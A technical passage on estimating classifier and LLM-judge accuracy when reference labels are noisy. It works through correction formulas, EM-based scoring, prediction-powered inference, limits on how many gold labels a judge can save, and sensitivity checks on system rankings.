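An evaluator can apply this formula separately to the items the system calls positive and those it calls negative. In Foody's example of 1,000 items, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The system calls 260 items positive, and the reference labels 90 of those positive. The formula gives (90 − 26) / 0.8, or 80 true positives. Among the 740 items the system calls negative, the reference labels another 90 positive, which gives (90 − 74) / 0.8, or 20 missed positives. The corrected recall of 80% and precision of 31% match the true values, whereas scoring directly against the reference gives 50% and 35%.

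Correcting every system with the same $r$ preserves their order on accuracy, because a higher apparent error always gives a higher corrected error. The version with two error rates can change the order, and it would undo the reversal described earlier, in which the reference missed 40% of the positives.

Both versions fail when the system and the reference share mistakes. The X-ray system in the opening example had an apparent error of 11% against a reference with 4% wrong labels. The correction lowers this to 7.6%, but the true error was 15% because the system had repeated all of the reference's mistakes. Su cites a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues in which estimates that assumed independent annotators became less reliable as dependence among the annotators grew.

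### Why averaging over posteriors is no cure

Scoring against Dawid-Skene posteriors instead of hard labels accounts for how doubtful each label is, but it can underestimate a classifier's accuracy even more. In the earlier example with three annotators, an outside classifier as accurate as each annotator had a true accuracy of 80%, but it scored 74% against the hard labels and 70% against the posteriors. Better calibration would not have helped, because those posteriors were already exact.

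The posteriors were exact given the annotators' labels, but they left out the outsider's own answer, which is also evidence. If the annotators split two to one, the majority answer has a posterior of 0.8, so an outsider that gives the minority answer gets 0.2 of a point. But the outsider is as reliable as any annotator, so its answer makes the vote two to two, and the probability that it is right is 0.5. If it sides with the majority, it gets 0.8 when it should get 0.94. When the credit for every item takes the outsider's answer into account, its score is exactly 80%.

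### Using the system's answers as evidence

Calculating that credit requires knowing how accurate the system is, which is what the evaluator wants to find out. Su gets around this by alternating between the two, much as EM does. For an item with annotator labels $z$ and system answer $\hat y$, the probability that the true label $y$ is positive is

$$P(y=1\mid \hat y,z)=\frac{\pi_1\,P(\hat y\mid 1)\,P(z\mid 1)}{\pi_1\,P(\hat y\mid 1)\,P(z\mid 1)+\pi_0\,P(\hat y\mid 0)\,P(z\mid 0)}$$

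where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the class priors. The procedure is:

1. Set the system's sensitivity and false alarm rate to 0.5, which makes its answers uninformative.
2. Compute the probability above for every item.
3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate the system's sensitivity and false alarm rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both rates change by less than 0.001.

For the outsider, the first round gives 69.8%, the same as scoring against the posteriors. The next three rounds give 76.3%, 78.6% and 79.4%, and the estimate converges to 80%.

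One version of the algorithm carries out step 3 by drawing 5,000 complete answer keys at random from the probabilities, scoring the system against each and averaging the scores. The spread of those scores also gives an interval for accuracy, precision or any other measure. Su never picks a single best answer key, arguing that its mistakes would carry over into the score.

Su's main simulation had 1,000 items, 20% of them positive, and five annotators who together gave about 2.8 labels per item. The table compares Su's estimates with two simpler methods. One uses the same probabilities but keeps only the most probable label for each item. The other scores the system against each annotator separately and averages the results.

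| Measure | True value | Su's estimate (95% interval) | Most probable labels | Average over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 70.0% (68.7–71.3) | 72.0% | 63.6% |
| Precision | 42.1% | 39.7% (37.3–42.0) | 40.2% | 43.1% |
| Recall | 81.0% | 79.5% (76.4–82.8) | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| False alarm rate | 31.6% | 32.8% (31.7–33.5) | 31.6% | 35.4% |

The most probable labels gave closer estimates on three of the four measures, but they overstated recall by almost six points and came with no interval. Su's intervals for precision and the false alarm rate narrowly missed the true values. Stronger evidence comes from 100 further simulated systems of varying quality, where Su's estimates of sensitivity and the false alarm rate were never off by more than 4.5 points. The method with hard labels was off by as much as 36 points because it often got stuck near a poor solution. With four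 classes, Su's method estimated an accuracy of 73.55%, compared with a true value of 73.50%.

These results are probably optimistic because Su gave the method the annotators' real error rates. In practice, those rates would come from a fitted model and contain errors. Lehner proposes a related method that estimates the experts' accuracy from how often they agree, then uses Bayesian updating to score systems that may be more accurate than the experts.

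Su also assumes that the system and the annotators err independently given the true label. A system that tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators would still score too high. The algorithm can include gold items by fixing their label probabilities at 0 or 1, but a few gold items among thousands of others would do little to correct this.

### Correcting scores with a gold sample

Correcting for a suspected bias without gold labels can make results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for judges' preference for long answers. On Nectar, a data set with seven ranked answers per prompt, longer answers did tend to rank higher. The correction therefore removed useful information, and the share of the top two answers that the method recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

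Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a gold sample to measure the bias directly. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the system matches the consensus on item $i$, and $g_i$ be 1 if it matches the gold label. With $m$ gold items and $n$ others, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{\text{others}}c_i+\frac1m\sum_{\text{gold}}(g_i-c_i)$$

Suppose a system matches the consensus on 84% of 1,000 items. On 200 gold items, it matches the gold labels six points more often than it matches the consensus, so its estimated accuracy is 90%. This correction works whether or not the system and the annotators share mistakes, because the gold items show the net effect of all the errors. But the gold items must be a random sample of the test items. If the evaluator chose them because they looked easy, the correction would be wrong for the rest.

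A tuned version, PPI++, controls how much the consensus counts:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1m\sum_{\text{gold}}g_i+\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{\text{others}}c_i-\frac1m\sum_{\text{gold}}c_i\right)$$

With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is the plain average over the gold sample, and with $\lambda=1$ it is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the cheap labels are. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the cheap labels follow the gold ones.

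Chen and colleagues derive the variance of each method for language-model judges. Take the earlier judge that fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of wrong ones, a system that is right 90% of the time, 200 gold items and 1,000 others. Their formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Gold sample alone | ±4.2 points |
| Inversion, with the judge's error rates estimated from the gold sample | ±8.3 |
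| PPI | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | ±3.7 |

Inversion does worst because it divides the errors in its estimated rates by a small number. Chen and colleagues prove that its large-sample variance is always higher than PPI's. Here PPI is also worse than using the gold sample alone. PPI++ is better than the gold sample alone, but only by as much as 50 more gold labels would be. For right-or-wrong verdicts, no other method that makes equally weak assumptions can do better than PPI++ in large samples.

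Unbiased scores can still give an unreliable ranking when the gold sample is small. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used PPI with gold labels for 5% of the questions, and the resulting rankings correlated with the true ranking at 0.77 on the GPQA benchmark and 0.79 on Omni-MATH. The intervals around both figures ran from below 0.5 to about 0.9.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the cheap verdicts and the gold verdicts across items. With unlimited cheap verdicts, PPI++ makes $m$ gold labels worth

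$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

The number of gold labels needed therefore falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, which agrees with the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). When $\rho^2$ is 0.2, 100 gold labels are equivalent to at most 125. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the reduction was also below a factor of 1.25 whenever $\rho^2$ was under about 0.2.

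Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, no unbiased method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose a system and a judge each answer 90 of 100 two-class questions correctly. The judge is most useful if they share no mistakes. It then marks the system's ten wrong answers as wrong, but it also marks ten right answers as wrong because the judge itself is mistaken on them, so half of its "wrong" verdicts are false. In this best case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 gold labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 180 without it.

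In experiments on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. The limit matters most for new systems, which may be better than any available judge. It also applies to crowd workers, since the proof doesn't depend on the source of the cheap judgments.

Dorner and colleagues show that using such a judge's labels without correction can rank systems exactly backwards. This happens in two-class tasks if every system is right wherever the judge is right. A better system correctly labels more of the items the judge gets wrong, and each of those correct labels is counted as an error.

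### Getting more from a small gold sample

Methods that risk some bias can beat the factor of two. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does so with Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), a relative of Dawid-Skene. Each classifier gives every item a probability for each class. SSME treats an item's probabilities from all the classifiers as a point and assumes that each true class forms its own cloud of points. EM fits the clouds, with the gold items fixed in their correct classes. SSME then draws labels for the other items from the fitted probabilities, scores every classifier against them, and averages the scores over many draws. As in Su's method, a classifier's own output counts as evidence about the true label.

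Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on hospital records, online comments, molecules, sentence pairs and news stories. Each test used 20, 50 or 100 gold items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and the true scores were calculated from thousands of other labelled items. On average, SSME's error was 5.1 times smaller than the error from using the gold sample alone, and 2.4 times smaller than the next best method's. The alternatives included Dawid-Skene and a PPI-type correction.

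Error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so matching that first figure by labelling alone would take about 26 times as many gold items. This is consistent with the limit from Dorner and colleagues, which covers a single judge and methods that are unbiased whatever the data look like. SSME uses several classifiers and relies on the clouds matching the true classes. If all the classifiers confidently misclassify one kind of item as another, those items will sit in the wrong cloud, and 20 gold labels may include none of them.

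In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) make a milder assumption. They use maximum likelihood to estimate a system's failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate, from both the gold items and the items that only the judge has marked. Without further restrictions, this method has the same large-sample variance as the best PPI++, according to Chen and colleagues' formulas. Shen and colleagues also require the judge's two rates to stay within 75% intervals calculated from the gold sample, which helps in small samples. For instance, if the judge caught 18 of 20 real failures in the gold sample, its sensitivity must lie between about 78% and 94%.

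The restriction prevents the fit from producing implausible error rates for the judge to explain a chance pattern in the other items. But a 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased. Overall, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, which makes the typical error less than 5% lower. A version that gives the judge separate error rates at different levels of confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when gold labels were scarce.

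Gold labels can also be used to calibrate a whole panel of judges. The usual advice is to keep the most accurate judges and drop the rest. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested this advice on four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two responses. Li weighted each judge by its record on half of the pairs, combined the votes into a probability, and fitted a curve to correct over- or underconfidence. Li then tested the result on the other half and repeated the process for 100 random splits.

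| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel did better than the five best judges on all four benchmarks, though the differences are small in absolute terms. On RewardBench 2, the full panel gave the right answer a typical probability of 99.4%, compared with 98.7% for the five best judges. Weak judges help because their disagreement marks the difficult pairs, and because the weighting can reverse the votes of a judge that is usually wrong. Without a calibration step, dropping weak judges sometimes improved the results.

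Li's method also needs a lot of gold data. It uses half of each benchmark, which is between 175 and about 1,490 pairs. It produces probabilities for items, not scores for systems. An evaluator who averaged those probabilities to score a new system would repeat the mistake that lowered the outsider's score by ten points.

### Labelling only the disputed items

Only the items on which two systems disagree affect the gap in their accuracy, so most gold labels on a random sample are wasted if the aim is to find the better system. In the first reversal described earlier, the systems disagreed on 1,300 of 10,000 items. Expert labels for those 1,300 would show that A was right on 800 and B on 500, which gives A's true lead of exactly three points.

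If 1,300 expert labels are too expensive, labeling a random sample of the disputed items is enough to estimate A's lead. With 130 of them, the margin of error would be about ±2.2 points. If the 130 items were instead drawn at random from the whole test set, only about 17 would be disputed, and the margin would be ±6.2 points. Reducing it to ±2.2 would take about eight times as many labels. Estimating each system's accuracy would also require labels for a random sample of the agreed items.

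The experts should not see which system gave which answer, or what the consensus was. If they miss the same faint shadows as the original annotators, they will confirm the wrong ranking.

Having experts review only the items on which one system disagrees with the consensus favours that system. Its score rises wherever the experts find that the consensus was wrong, while other systems' correct answers stay marked as errors where they contradict the consensus on unreviewed items. Evaluators should therefore choose items based on disagreement between the systems and apply the same rule to every system.

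### Bounds without any labels

Sometimes nobody can label items reliably, but it is clear that certain items share a label. For example, malware analysts may be confident that two nearly identical files belong to the same family without knowing which family it is. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, show how to use such groups to calculate an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy.

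Take ten files that form five matching pairs. If a classifier puts the two files of a pair in different families, at least one of its answers must be wrong. A classifier that splits two of the five pairs therefore has at least two wrong answers, and its accuracy can't exceed 80%. In general, if $R_k$ are the groups, $C_i$ is the set of items to which the classifier gives label $i$, and $N$ is the number of items,

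$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_k\max_i|C_i\cap R_k|+\frac{\epsilon}{N}$$

The last term allows for up to $\epsilon$ items in the wrong group. If one of the ten files were in the wrong group, the limit would rise to 90%. Joyce and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on precision, which they define as a measure of whether items with the same predicted label really belong together.

The bounds are loose if the groups are small, and when every item is its own group, the limit on accuracy is 100%. Joyce and colleagues note that the choice of $\epsilon$ doesn't change the order of the classifiers' bounds, since it shifts them all equally. But the classifiers' accuracies aren't necessarily in the same order as their bounds. For example, a classifier that gives every file the same label never splits a group, so its limit is also 100%. The method works best for ruling out a claimed score,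 especially when there are many classes. Joyce and colleagues used it to find evidence that the original benchmark results for AVClass, a popular malware-labelling tool, may have been overfitted.

### Finding the consensus labels most likely to be wrong

An evaluator with a small budget for human review may want to know which consensus labels to check. Dawid-Skene's posteriors offer one guide, but they look confident when annotators share a mistake. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for panels of language-model judges, called SCUR, that needs no gold labels. It combines three signals:

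- $z^U$ measures how evenly the panel is divided.
- $z^C$ measures how uncertain individual judges are, and how far their stated confidence departs from what the other judges' answers predict.
- $z^S$ measures how much the verdicts change when someone swaps the order of the two responses or rewords the instructions.

Each signal is a percentile among comparable items, and the risk is

$$\text{SCUR}=1-\left[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\right]^{1/3}$$

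One high signal counts for more in this risk score than in a plain average. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.71, while their average is 0.63. The third signal can catch some cases in which the judges agree for a bad reason, such as a shared preference for whichever response comes first.

Ba and colleagues ranked items by risk and counted the wrong majority votes in the safer half.

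| Benchmark | Wrong votes, all items | Safer half by Dawid-Skene | Safer half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR beat Dawid-Skene on all five tests, though the last had only 40 items and a simpler measure of uncertainty came close on HaluEval, with 8.1%. The safer half still contained many errors, and on Chatbot Arena a fifth of its labels were wrong. An evaluator who had people check the riskier half and accepted the rest would therefore be using pseudo-gold again. Checking a random sample of the low-risk items too would be better, because the evaluator could use it to estimate how many errors remain.

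### Testing which rankings survive

If gold labels are unavailable, or too few to settle the matter, an evaluator can still ask how badly the reference's errors would have to favour one system to change the ranking. On a two-class task this takes little arithmetic. Let $h_A$ be the share of the reference's mistakes that system A repeats, and $h_B$ the share that B repeats. The apparent-error identity then gives

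$$\text{true lead of A}=\text{apparent lead of A}+2r\,(h_B-h_A)$$

A's apparent lead is therefore wrong only if $h_A$ exceeds $h_B$ by more than the apparent lead divided by $2r$. In the opening example, 4% of the reference labels were wrong and the first system had an apparent lead of two percentage points, so the threshold was 0.02 / 0.08, or 25 percentage points. The first system had repeated all the reference's mistakes and the second none, a difference of 100 points, so the apparent order was wrong.

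The shares of the reference's mistakes that two systems repeat can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so a lead of more than $2r$ is always safe. Suppose four systems have apparent accuracies of 92% (A), 90.5% (B), 87% (C) and 79% (D). The table shows how much larger the leader's share would have to be, in percentage points, for the order to be wrong.

| Apparent order | Apparent lead | If 5% of labels are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
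|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 1.5 points | 15 | 7.5 |
| B above C | 3.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| A above C | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| C above D | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| B above D | 11.5 | Can't reverse | 57.5 |
| A above D | 13 | Can't reverse | 65 |

The evaluator then has to decide how large a difference is plausible. If it is at most 20 points, every pairwise ranking except A above B holds when 5% of the labels are wrong. When 10% are wrong, B above C is also in doubt. A useful report would list the pairwise rankings that hold under each assumption instead of a single ranking of all four. These thresholds don't account for sampling error, so a small test set needs an extra margin.

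The plausible difference depends on where the systems came from. Twenty points may be too small if A learned from the same annotators' labels and B didn't, or if A belongs to the same model family as some of the judges. Refitting the consensus with different dependence models can also help if the evaluator reports every result, as Keddie and colleagues did for the melioidosis tests.

A gold sample can measure $h_A$ and $h_B$ directly, but only the items with a wrong reference label are informative. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 300 random gold items will contain about 15 of them. Suppose A repeats nine of those mistakes and B repeats five of the same nine. The estimated difference is 27 percentage points, enough to put B ahead of A, but it comes from only four items. Labelling more of the items on which A and B disagree would settle their order with far fewer labels than enlarging the random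 sample.
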